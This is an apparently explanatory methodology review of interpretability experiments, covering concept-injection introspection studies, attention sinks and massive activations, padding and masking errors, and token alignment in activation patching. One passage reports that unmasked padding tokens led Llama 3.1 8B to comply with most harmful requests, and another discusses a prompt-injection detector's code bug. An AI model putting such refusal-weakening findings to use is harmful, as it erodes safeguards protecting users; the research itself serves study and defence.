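How researchers inject the vector can matter as much as the prompt's wording. Singh and colleagues injected Qwen2.5 72B at one layer at a time and found no detection at any of the many layers and strengths they tried. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected the same model across 28 layers during an earlier turn of the conversation. With the true description, accuracy was 55% without a document and 79–94% with one. Singh and colleagues' result therefore shows only that the model failed under their setup.

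Studies also differ in whether they keep injecting the vector while the model answers. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in Qwen3-235B by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but the model named the concept much less often when they injected it at middle or late layers. Differences in when the injection stops are therefore more likely to explain disagreements about identification than about detection.

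Finally, some studies read probabilities and others grade written answers. A rise from 0.2% to 0.3% is invisible in 100 written answers, so a prompt could make an existing effect visible just by moving the model closer to saying yes. The document about introspection also seems to have made Qwen's answer much more sensitive to the injection. When the published averages are converted to logits, injection had an effect of about 0.4 without the document and 4.4 with it, while the document alone raised the logit for yes by only about 1.4.

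A model's failure to report a concept is also weak evidence that the concept had no effect. In Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the logit lens showed a strong "yes" that appeared a few layers before the end and then faded. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), injected pain states changed a model's behaviour, and the model could be trained to name them. Without that training, it reported them more often than under matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

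### What the model detects

Singh and colleagues also tested whether text alone could lead a model to report an injection. They began the prompt with statements such as "You are obsessed with [concept]" and injected nothing. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection. The researchers conclude that models may detect anything irregular, whether from the prompt or an injection.

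But the model could choose only between an injection and no injection, and neither answer describes a prompt that pushes the model toward a concept. When the researchers added prompt manipulation as a third option, the models still confused it with injection. With the dialogue wording, Llama 3.1 70B reported an injection on 40.2% of injected trials and prompt manipulation on 37.6% of them. Its answers were still somewhat related to the truth, since it reported an injection on only 17.3% of trials with a manipulated prompt and 11.7% of control trials.

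A researcher can avoid the bias towards "yes" by asking where the injection occurred. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a vector at one of them, and asked which one it was. With injection at the best early layer, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. Its yes-or-no answers had shown no sign of detection beyond the general shift towards "yes". When the vector was injected beyond about layer 8, the model did no better than chance at picking the sentence.

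This question still tells the model that an injection occurred. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also includes trials without an injection, where the right answer is "none". On injected trials, three models located the vector more often than chance, whether the labels for the ten positions were in order or shuffled. Random vectors of the same length did not produce this result. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a calibration round, so accuracy for an arbitrary concept would probably be lower.

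## Attention sinks and the beginning-of-sequence token

The first token of a prompt is rarely the subject of a patching experiment, but it often receives most of the model's attention, and its activation can have a far larger norm than any other token's. This makes the first position a misleading place to patch, and mishandling its token can distort results elsewhere in the prompt.

### Four things that often coincide

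Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every text. This token is in the vocabulary but has no meaning of its own. Position zero is the first place in the sequence, whichever token occupies it. An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of the attention although its token carries little information.

A massive activation is a single, extremely large entry in the vector at one position, not the whole vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an entry as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

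When a Llama model reads a text with BOS, the BOS token, the attention sink and a massive activation are all at the first position. This is not true in every case. Qwen and Pythia models don't use BOS, so an ordinary word occupies position zero. LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at the first full stop or line break as well as at the start. *House of Cards* (2024) found that when a text had no BOS, Mistral-7B had a massive activation at the first full stop and none at position zero. Adding BOS moved the activation to the BOS token. Removing BOS, blocking attention to the sink and deleting the massive activation are therefore different experiments.

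### How a sink forms

Attention weights must add up to 1, so an attention head can't give every token a weight of zero. Even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this as a widely discussed explanation for sinks. Putting the weight on a position with a short value vector has the least effect, because the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

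*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS. The head's value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at BOS, so the head makes a large update after an apostrophe and a tiny one otherwise.

A moderate lead in score is enough to produce a sink, because attention converts scores into weights exponentially. If 99 tokens each have a score of 0 and BOS has a score of 8, BOS receives e⁸ / (e⁸ + 99), or about 97% of the attention.

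The first position suits this role because every later token can attend to it. It also differs from the others in a way that a model can detect: nothing comes before it, so it attends only to itself. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how Llama models turn this difference into a sink:

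1. In the first layers, attention at position zero returns that position's own value vector, unmixed. At other positions it averages several value vectors, which partly cancel out.
2. An early MLP responds to the unmixed signal by adding very large values in a few dimensions. In LLaMA2-7B, this happens in the second layer.
3. Later layers add little in those dimensions, so the large values stay in the residual stream until layers near the end cancel them.
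4. Before each attention layer, a normalisation step divides the vector by its length. The massive values make up almost all of that length, so the other entries shrink to nearly nothing, and the result is almost the same vector whatever the token was.
5. The key at position zero is therefore nearly constant, and many heads have queries that match it.

Peng and colleagues support the first step with a simple model. Suppose all value vectors have length 1, and any two of them have an average cosine similarity of s. Then

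expected squared length of the attention output = s + (1 − s) × (sum of the squared weights)

At position zero the only weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. With s = 0.3, a position that attends equally to ten tokens has a squared length of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, or a length of about 0.61. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length fell from 0.87 at position zero to 0.59 at position 64.

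The sink and the large values also appear at the same depth. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in LLaMA2-7B, attention to the first token and the norm of that token's activation both increase sharply at around layer 2.

### Is it the token or the position?

Barbero and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters and varied how BOS appeared in training. They measured the share of attention heads that give the first position an average weight above 0.3.

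| Training data | Text at test time | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only between documents | with the marker first | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Marker only between documents | without it | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| BOS always first | with BOS | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| BOS always first | without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A loss of 2.69 corresponds to choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7.56 to choosing among about 1,900. The models trained with BOS always in first position came to depend on that token, while the others formed a sink at position zero with whatever token was there.

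In GPT-2, the attention sink depends on the position. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so researchers can change the two separately. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, using 300 texts of 40 tokens each. Tokens in the second half of the text gave the first position 56.3% of their attention on average. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left 99.7% of that attention in place, while replacing the first position's vector with the second position's left 3.0%.

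Ran-Milo and colleagues also identified the parts of GPT-2 that turn the position vector into a sink, including the first layer's MLP and a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. Removing the constant left 44.7% of the sink. Many other models lack this constant but still have sinks, so they conclude that sinks form differently in different architectures.

Llama models can form an attention sink with or without the BOS token. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS from the input of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of heads with a sink fell from 93.69% to 89.40%. From the third layer upwards, the share hardly changed (95.39% with BOS and 95.35% without), so the model still formed the sink within two layers. In Mistral-7B, removing BOS reduced the share from 87.45% to 1.87%.

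Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. In a long training text, later tokens therefore can't attend to the first one. But Llama and Mistral differ in other ways, and the measurement covers only position zero. Given the result in *House of Cards*, Mistral's sink may have moved to the first full stop instead of vanishing. This would also help explain why Mistral's loss on short texts fell slightly without BOS, from 2.44 to 2.39, while Llama's rose from 2.66 to 2.79.

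### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations help create sinks in standard Llama models, but sinks can form without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different normalisation steps. The standard version had a sink in 46.0% of its heads, and its largest activation was 3,818. When they replaced normalisation with a function that limits each activation separately, 61.0% of heads had a sink, but the largest activation was 153. The two versions predicted text about equally well.

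*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a similar result from earlier work, in which changing how gradients flow during training suppressed massive activations while the attention sinks remained.

In trained models, the link between very large activations and attention to BOS depends on the architecture. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, fixed the three dimensions with the largest values to zero or to their median at every layer. Average attention to BOS fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, barely changed in GPT-2 (0.547 and 0.550), and rose from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410M. The test used only eight texts, but fixing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

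Some newer models may have neither attention sinks nor massive activations. Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the current activation, which can bring the output close to zero without a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that most such gates removed both sinks and massive activations with little effect on prediction quality. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gating cut attention to the first token from 0.084 to 0.013 in Pythia-410M. Researchers therefore need to measure the sink in the model they are studying before relying on results from another.

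### Patching a state that both prompts share

If two prompts begin with the same token, their activations at position zero are identical at every layer. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, causal attention keeps the first token from ever receiving information from any other. Its activation at each layer depends only on its own activation one layer below:

activation at layer ℓ + 1 = F(activation at layer ℓ)

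The function F and its starting point, the embedding of the first token, are the same for every prompt, so all the later activations must be the same too.

Patching at position zero therefore replaces a vector with a copy of itself. The effect is zero at every layer and on every metric, for both denoising and noising, and for the output of any single head or MLP at that position. The same holds at every position in a longer shared opening. In "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", the activations are identical at BOS and "The", and first differ at the landmark.

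The argument requires the shared token to be at the same position in both runs, with nothing before it, such as padding. Even then, small rounding differences can arise if the software processes the two prompts in batches of different sizes. Any other non-zero effect at a shared first token indicates a bug, so patching that token is a useful check on the code.

A patching map with a blank first column doesn't show whether the model needs that position. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by changing massive activations directly. In LLaMA2-13B, these occur only at the first token, in two dimensions. Setting both entries to zero at one layer raised perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss) from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left it at 4.88. The model therefore depends on these two values being large, but not on how they vary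 from text to text.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on many models, this time with BOS. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia articles for five of these models.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
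| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |

When BOS is at position zero, the last column is informative only for other positions, such as full stops. The activation at position zero never varies in that case, so setting an entry to its average changes nothing. Sun, Chen and colleagues mostly left BOS out, so the first token did vary in their experiment.

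For GPT-2, the size of the effect also depends on how many activations the researcher changes. Zeroing the massive entries at one layer barely affected the model, but Li raised its loss from 3.8 to 8.3 by changing the three dimensions at every layer and for every token, including tokens without massive activations.

Patching, averaging and zeroing thus give different results for the same state because they measure different things. Patching measures the effect of a difference between two prompts, and this state is the same in both. To find out whether the model uses the state at all, a researcher has to remove it or block attention to it.

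Patching can still detect a change in how later tokens attend to the sink. If a head attends from a later token to BOS in one prompt and to an apostrophe in the other, its output at that token differs between the prompts, and patching that output can have an effect.

### Leaving out BOS or adding it twice

Without BOS, the first word of the text takes the sink position, and its activation vector soon loses most of its variation across texts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS. Massive activations appeared at the first word in layer 7. From there until near the end of the model, the word's activation vector pointed in nearly the same direction for texts from quite different tasks. Peng and colleagues found the same after two layers in Llama 3.1 8B without BOS. An ordinary first word is enough to produce massive activations.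 Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models, and in each model more than 98% of tokens developed them at position zero.

Leaving out BOS could mislead a researcher who compares "Paris is a city in" with "Rome is a city in". In Llama, patching at the first word should have an effect in the first two layers and then almost none. The researcher might conclude that Llama always passes on the name of a city that early. Adding BOS would change the computation itself, because the name would be at the second position, where its activation could keep gathering information through many more layers.

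Decoding experiments run the same risk when the source prompt is a single word. If the software leaves out BOS, the decoder receives a sink state instead of an ordinary activation for the word. For models without BOS, starting every prompt with the same neutral word keeps the word of interest out of position zero.

BOS can also affect patches at other positions. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. Without BOS, the change spread much further and the attention patterns were smoother. This is close to a patching experiment, but they measured changes in activations, not in the model's answer, so the result doesn't show how much a typical patching map would change.

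In Mistral, leaving out BOS may also make the sink's position depend on punctuation. If the first full stop is at position 5 in one prompt and position 9 in the other, copying the activation at position 5 from the first prompt into the second would replace an ordinary word's state with a sink state. The effect of the patch would then have little to do with the word's meaning.

Another mistake is to add BOS twice. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports this error in the published code of a tool that detects prompt injection from attention patterns. The chat template inserted one BOS, and the tokenizer added another by default. This shifted every later token one position to the right, so the tool measured attention over the wrong spans of text.

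The same mistake in patching code would select the token before the intended one, so a researcher who meant to patch "Tower" might patch the end of "Eiffel" instead. The error would be hard to notice from the model's output, since Peng and colleagues found that a second BOS raised Llama 3.1 8B's loss only from 2.66 to 2.68. Printing the tokens with their positions is the easiest way to catch it.

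### Noise, averages and decoded sink states

Massive activations should distort several other common procedures. The examples below are calculations, not experimental results. They assume that the activation at position zero has a value of 2,600 in one dimension and that its other entries together have a length of 26. They also assume that ordinary activations have a length of 26 and are close to zero in the massive dimension.

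Some patching experiments corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its activations. Noise with a length of 26 would overwhelm an ordinary activation but hardly change the direction of the sink state. Scaling the noise to the average activation length in the text makes it too large for ordinary tokens, because the sink raises the average. With one sink and 19 ordinary tokens, the average is about 155, six times the length of an ordinary activation.

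If a researcher adds noise to the embeddings before the first layer, the effect should depend on how the model forms its attention sink. Noise on the first token should have little effect on GPT-2's sink, which survived the removal of that token's embedding. In a model whose sink depends on the BOS embedding, the same noise could remove the sink and disrupt the model's processing of the whole text.

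In a text of 20 tokens, the average activation over all positions is 130 in the massive dimension. Replacing an ordinary activation with this average would insert a value that no ordinary token has. Subtracting one average from another doesn't always help. If the texts in one set have 10 tokens each and those in the other have 20, the averages in that dimension are 260 and 130, and the difference of 130 reflects the length of the texts, not their meaning. Researchers can avoid both problems by leaving out the first position or averaging each position separately.

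Two sink states whose ordinary entries are completely unrelated still have a cosine similarity of 2,600² / (2,600² + 26²), or 0.9999. A near-perfect similarity therefore doesn't prove that the two activations contain the same information, although normalisation leaves later layers little access to the ordinary entries.

The fraction of variance explained, which researchers use to evaluate natural language autoencoders, has a similar weakness. In a text of 20 tokens, a decoder that reproduced the massive value but output the average for everything else would score about 0.998. Evaluations should therefore exclude sink positions or report them separately.

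When BOS comes first, its activation is the same for every text, so it can't contain information about the text. If a decoder's output for that activation is about Korean history, that content must come from the decoding prompt, the verbalizer or chance. This makes the BOS activation a built-in negative control for any decoding method.

The activation could also disturb the decoding prompt. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed in GPT-2 that swapping the processed position signals of the first two positions removes the sink from the first position, and they describe the sink as moving with the signal. An unscaled sink state inserted at "x" could likewise turn the placeholder into a second sink, which later tokens would attend to for reasons unrelated to the question. Rescaling the inserted vector shortens it but keeps its unusual direction, so rescaling may not prevent this.

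### Sinks as working parts of the model

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep information from different tokens from blending too much as it passes through many layers, so it would be wrong to treat sinks as an artifact to remove before studying a model. If they are right, larger models and longer texts should need stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give BOS an average weight above 0.8 rises from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Small models that Barbero and colleagues trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many.

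The success of gated attention shows that a model doesn't need sinks if it has another way to switch heads off. In a model trained with sinks, moderately weakening them may work better than removing them. Shi and colleagues weakened the sink in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking some of the dimensions that feed into it. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 53.8% to 54.3%.

A sink may also do more than absorb unused attention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which studies image models, distinguishes sinks that contribute almost nothing from sinks that send the same update to many positions. Both kinds have similar attention weights, so researchers have to examine the value vectors as well. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis that found global information in the sinks of models that process both images and text. In a causal model, an activation at position zero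 can't contain information about later tokens, but a sink further along can contain information about the tokens before it.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the sink for ablation, which means disabling a component to see what it does. They wanted to know why models complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is" with an amphibian. At chosen layers, they let the last token attend only to the first token and itself. This stopped the attention heads from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, but the MLPs still worked normally.

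The method builds on how heads already behave when they have no specific task. In six models, the last token already directed 63.9% to 79.5% of its attention to those two positions. Restricting its attention to them should therefore disturb the model less than setting the heads' outputs to zero.

Disabling attention in this way from a middle or late layer onwards improved accuracy on negated prompts in all six models. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. Skipping the later layers altogether with the logit lens gave 53.6% and 61.6%, respectively. The researchers report results for the best starting layer in each model, which makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new prompts. Still, the improvement in all six models supports their conclusion that some later heads promote the wrong answer.

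They also disabled short runs of layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy, while disabling those around layer 17 improved it. Path patching, which replaced attention outputs with those from a prompt without the negation, also pointed to the middle layers. But if such a patch changes the answer, the cause could be either the loss of information about "not" or the information added from the other prompt. Sink ablation needs no second prompt, so only the loss of information could explain a change.

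The ablation has the side effect of increasing the remaining attention weights, because they must again add up to 1. If the last token and the sink together had 64% of the attention before, their weights grow by a factor of about 1.6 on average. This increases what the head copies from the last token and anything it adds from the sink.

Zhou and colleagues describe the first token as a BOS token without meaningful information, but two of their six models are Qwen models, which don't normally use one. In those models, the first token would be an ordinary word such as "An" or "Here". This probably matters little in their experiment, since the word is the same with and without the negation. If a study's prompts began with the word of interest, the ablation could let some information about that word through in the early layers, before the first token's activation becomes nearly constant.

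## Padding tokens

When researchers run prompts of different lengths together, the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, often in front of the text. A correctly configured model ignores them. Otherwise, padding can change the activations at every word or move a patch to the wrong word, usually without an error message.

### What makes padding inert

Patching studies often involve hundreds of prompts, and a graphics processor handles them much faster in batches than one at a time. A batch is a table with one row per prompt and one column per token, so all rows must have the same length. Two settings keep the padding from affecting the result:

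- The attention mask marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0. Attention gives every column marked 0 a score of minus infinity, and therefore a weight of zero.
- The position numbers tell the model where each token stands in the text. They should be the same as if the prompt had run alone.

Suppose a batch contains "The capital of Italy is" and "Rome is in", with one token per word and no BOS token. The shorter prompt needs two padding tokens.

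| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | The | capital | of | Italy | is |
| **Shorter prompt, padded left** | padding | padding | Rome | is | in |
| Attention mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct position number | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Shorter prompt, padded right** | Rome | is | in | padding | padding |
| Attention mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct position number | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | – |

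When "Rome is in" runs alone, position 2 is "in". In the batch, a patch at column 2 still lands on "in" with right padding, but it lands on "Rome" with left padding, even if the mask and position numbers are correct. Code that counts from the end works with left padding but fails with right padding, where the last column is a padding token. Looking up each word's column after padding avoids both mistakes.

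Right padding is safer when a researcher only needs activations or the prediction after the prompt. The real tokens come first, so causal attention prevents them from attending to the padding. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, note that padding hidden this way has exactly zero effect on the real tokens.

Generating text usually requires left padding, because the software reads the next token from the last column, but tokenizers often pad on the right by default. *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, a change to the transformers library, makes the library's text-generation pipeline switch to left padding automatically.

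Users of that library also can't rely on the model to create the mask. A reply in *Do automatically generated attention masks ignore padding?* explains that most models can't identify the padding token, so the user has to pass the model the mask that the tokenizer returns.

Left padding can also cause an obvious failure. The causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself, and if that position is padding, the padding mask blocks this too, so its attention weights become zero divided by zero. In *Left padded transformer input with causal mask*, a user reports invalid values for every padded sequence. These values can spread to the real tokens even when padding gets zero attention weight, because zero times an invalid value is still invalid.

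Models without attention can't exclude padding tokens by setting their attention weights to zero. *Falcon Mamba* (2024) describes one such language model, which carries information forward in a running state. Its developers instead set the hidden states at left-padding positions to zero before and after a step that mixes neighbouring tokens.

### Absolute and relative positions

GPT-2 needs correct position numbers as well as a correct mask, because it has a learned vector for each absolute position. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi reports that GPT-2 continued "Hello, my dog is cute" with a sensible sentence about a puppy, but repeated "hello" when given four padding tokens on the left and a correct mask. A reply points out that the user had not passed position numbers, so "Hello" received number 4 instead of 0.

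In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues found more generally that models with absolute positions break down on sentences with shifted position numbers. In GPT-2, the visible tokens may also have no normal attention sink, because the sink depends on the vector for position zero, which only a masked token has in this example.

Most newer models, including Llama, use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Position then affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens. In the left-padded example, "in" is two places after "Rome" whether their positions are 2 and 0 or 4 and 2. Shifting the whole prompt should therefore cause only small rounding differences, provided the mask is correct.

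Padding in the middle of a prompt increases the distance between the text on either side, such as an instruction padded to a fixed length and the question that follows. Tong and colleagues point out that giving the padding an embedding of zero doesn't prevent this. The researcher has to keep the original position numbers of the later tokens or reserve the same number of places in every prompt.

Position numbers may also depend on how the researcher calls the model. A text-generation function may derive them from the mask, while a direct call, which most patching code uses, may number the columns from 0. *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an annotated copy of code from the widely used patching library TransformerLens, shows that the library computes the mask automatically for left padding and uses it to correct absolute positions.

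The padding mask isn't applied automatically when a run starts at an intermediate layer. If a researcher uses left padding, saves the residual stream before layer 10, edits one activation and runs only the remaining layers, they must pass the mask themselves. Otherwise the real tokens can attend to the padding from layer 10 onwards.

### One token with three roles

GPT-2 has no padding token, so researchers commonly use its end-of-text token for padding. TransformerLens does this automatically for any model without a padding token, and also uses the end-of-text token as the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token if the model lacks one. The same token can then mean padding, the beginning of a text, or the end of one.

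By default, the library also adds a BOS token. If the end token serves as both BOS and padding, "Rome is in" with two padding tokens on the left becomes three end tokens followed by three words. The first two are padding and should be masked, but the third is the BOS token and should stay visible. The three tokens are identical, so code that doesn't account for the BOS token may mask them all, which makes "Rome" the first visible token. Code that allows for a BOS token when there is none may leave one padding token visible.

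An end token can also occur inside a text, for example between two documents. TransformerLens therefore treats end tokens as padding only when they form an unbroken run at the padded end of the row, according to its *transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*. Masking every end token would also hide the real boundaries.

With right padding, the prediction in the last column is GPT-2's continuation after an end token. A reply in *Batch generation with GPT2* advises padding on the left because generation continues from the rightmost token. Another reply warns that text generated after GPT-2's padding is gibberish even when the position numbers are correct, because the model never learned to continue from padding.

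### What happens when the mask is missing

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced a masking error to measure its effect on ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and set the mask to treat them as real text. The results show how models react to padding that they can attend to, not to padding that the mask hides.

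Padding changed activations most in Llama 2 7B and 13B, Qwen 1.8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and changed them little in the Gemma models. The measure was the cosine similarity between activations with and without padding on 128 ordinary instructions, averaged over all layers. The refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, shifted in much the same way.

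Answer quality fell sharply in both Llama 2 models and Qwen 1.8B with four or more padding tokens. When asked "Are you a human?", Llama 2 7B gave a normal answer with four padding tokens, an empty one with eight and a string of unrelated words and digits with sixteen. Llama 3.1 8B was more resistant. It mostly refused harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but with 128 it complied with 77.5% of the requests.

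Tong and colleagues derive a bound that helps explain why the amount of padding matters. Let s be the share of a head's attention that goes to padding. The head's new output is then a weighted average:

new output = (1 − s) × old output + s × average value vector of the padding

If padding tokens receive a total share s of a head's attention, and no value vector is longer than C, they can change the head's output by at most 2sC. A correct mask makes s zero. Without one, many padding tokens can together receive a large share of the attention even if each receives little. If a single padding token would receive 1%, then 32 tokens with the same score would together receive about 24%, and 128 would receive about 56%. The bound applies to one head with its other inputs unchanged, and the changes can build up over many layers.

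A real masking error could distort a comparison in a way that this experiment doesn't test. Himelstein and colleagues gave all prompts the same amount of padding within each condition, but in a real batch, shorter prompts receive more. Suppose a researcher pads every prompt to 30 tokens, and the harmful prompts average 12 tokens while the harmless ones average 20. The harmful prompts then receive an average of 18 padding tokens, and the harmless ones 10. Without a mask, the "refusal direction" also includes the effect of eight extra padding tokens.

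### Has padding changed a patching result?

No published patching result is known to have changed because of a padding error. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because they often can't be detected from the output and papers seldom describe their masks.

In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, the user louislichen reports that a batch of prompts gave different results from the same prompts run one at a time. They were running Llama 3.1 8B in a tool that replaces the model's MLPs with more interpretable components. They had already worked around a similar problem with left padding in TransformerLens and suspected padding or the mask here too, but the report doesn't establish the cause.

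The closest published case is the prompt-injection detector from the previous section, whose doubled BOS token shifted positions as an extra padding token would. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that the code also overestimated the lengths of the instruction and the data by one token each. The detector used these spans to choose which attention heads to monitor, so the error could affect that choice as well as the final score.

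Researchers can check for padding errors by running each prompt alone and in a batch, then comparing the activations at the same words. Small rounding differences are normal. Testing one padding length may not be enough. In *Bug Report*, atbolsh found that a version of Gemma 4 gave corrupted predictions for a prompt with non-text input when it had exactly seven padding tokens on the left, but worked at neighbouring lengths.

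### Padding as a way to keep a token in place

Researchers sometimes add padding deliberately. In its control for the token-repetition prompt, the Patchscopes study replaced the examples with padding, which kept the patched token at its original position. If the activation came from position 9, for example, nine padding tokens came first.

Padding before the final token is meant to keep any effect of position constant, but whether it does depends on the mask and the position numbers. If the mask hides the padding and the software derives the position numbers from the mask, the final token receives number 0, so its position is not kept constant. If the mask hides the padding but the position numbers still count it, the token has the intended position but can attend only to itself, as a first token does. If the padding is visible, the token attends to the padding's meaningless states.

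The control's weaker results may be due to the padding as well as the missing examples. The model was LLaMA2 13B, whose chat version was among the most sensitive to visible padding in Himelstein and colleagues' tests. One could separate the two causes by keeping the examples and varying only the position numbers.

### When a model uses its padding

Some text-to-image models use padding tokens in their computation. These models have a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model, which produces an image from them. Developers usually pad prompts to a fixed length, such as 77 tokens for Stable Diffusion XL and 512 for FLUX, and the models can process padding tokens like any others.

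In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to test whether six text-to-image models use padding tokens. They encoded each prompt with its padding, and separately encoded a sequence of only padding to get "clean" padding vectors with no information about the prompt. They then replaced either the padding or the prompt's own tokens with clean vectors and generated an image from the mixture. They repeated this for 500 prompts with ten random seeds each.

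The table gives the Kernel Inception Distance between the resulting images, as a group, and those made with the complete encoding. A lower distance means the two groups are more similar. A frozen encoder is one that the developers did not train further for making images.

| Model | Text encoder | Only the prompt's tokens kept | Only the padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
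| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| LDM | trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

The frozen encoders put almost nothing useful into the padding. But in LLaMA-UNet, which combines a Llama text encoder with an image generator, the padding alone produced images closer to the originals than the prompt tokens did. Most of the information was in the padding nearest to the prompt. When Toker and colleagues weakened the weights that training had added to the encoder, the encoder used fewer padding tokens, which suggests that the model learned to use padding during training for image generation.

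FLUX also uses its padding, but only during diffusion. Its diffusion model lets text and image tokens update each other, so padding that starts without information can gain some. In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, the diffusion model uses the text vectors but never changes them. The researchers therefore repeated the replacement in FLUX before every attention block at every diffusion step.

They compared the new images with the originals using CLIP, a model that scores how similar two images are. The complete prompt scored 1.0, the prompt's tokens alone 0.91, the padding alone 0.72, and clean padding throughout 0.46. On the normalised scale used for patching, with clean padding as 0 and the complete prompt as 1, the prompt's tokens recover about 0.83 of the similarity and the padding about 0.48. These add up to more than 1, so their contributions probably overlap.

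When Toker and colleagues asked for a raccoon asleep on a couch in a cozy living room, the padding tokens alone produced an image that had a cozy style but otherwise matched the prompt poorly. A researcher who patched only the encoder's output would conclude that FLUX ignores padding. One who patched only the word tokens during diffusion could miss some of the places where the model stores the style.

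## Which token position is patched or read

A token's position can mean its index, its role, or its distance from the output. The index is its place counted from the start of the text, the role is what it does there (such as ending the name of a landmark), and the distance is the number of tokens between it and the point where the model answers. In prompts of equal length built from one template, each index has the same role and distance in every prompt, so a researcher can patch index 5 throughout and always patch the same kind of token. When prompts differ in length, the same index can fall on tokens with different roles. Padding can also shift indices, and index zero is a special case because of attention sinks.

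### Aligning prompts of different lengths

The prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" show the problem. Suppose the model splits "Colosseum" into "Col", "os", "se" and "um", while "Eiffel" and "Tower" take one token each.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source prompt | BOS | The | Eiffel | Tower | is | in | – | – |
| Target prompt | BOS | The | Col | os | se | um | is | in |

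Matching tokens by index pairs "in", where the model has to answer, with "um", the end of the landmark's name. If a patch at index 5 changed the answer to "Paris", the activation would have come from "in", where the model had already worked out its answer. The researcher might mistakenly conclude that the model stores the city at the end of the landmark's name.

If we count positions from the end, "in" lines up with "in" and "Tower" with "um". This works only because the same words follow both names. If the target prompt ended with "is located in", "Tower" would line up with "is".

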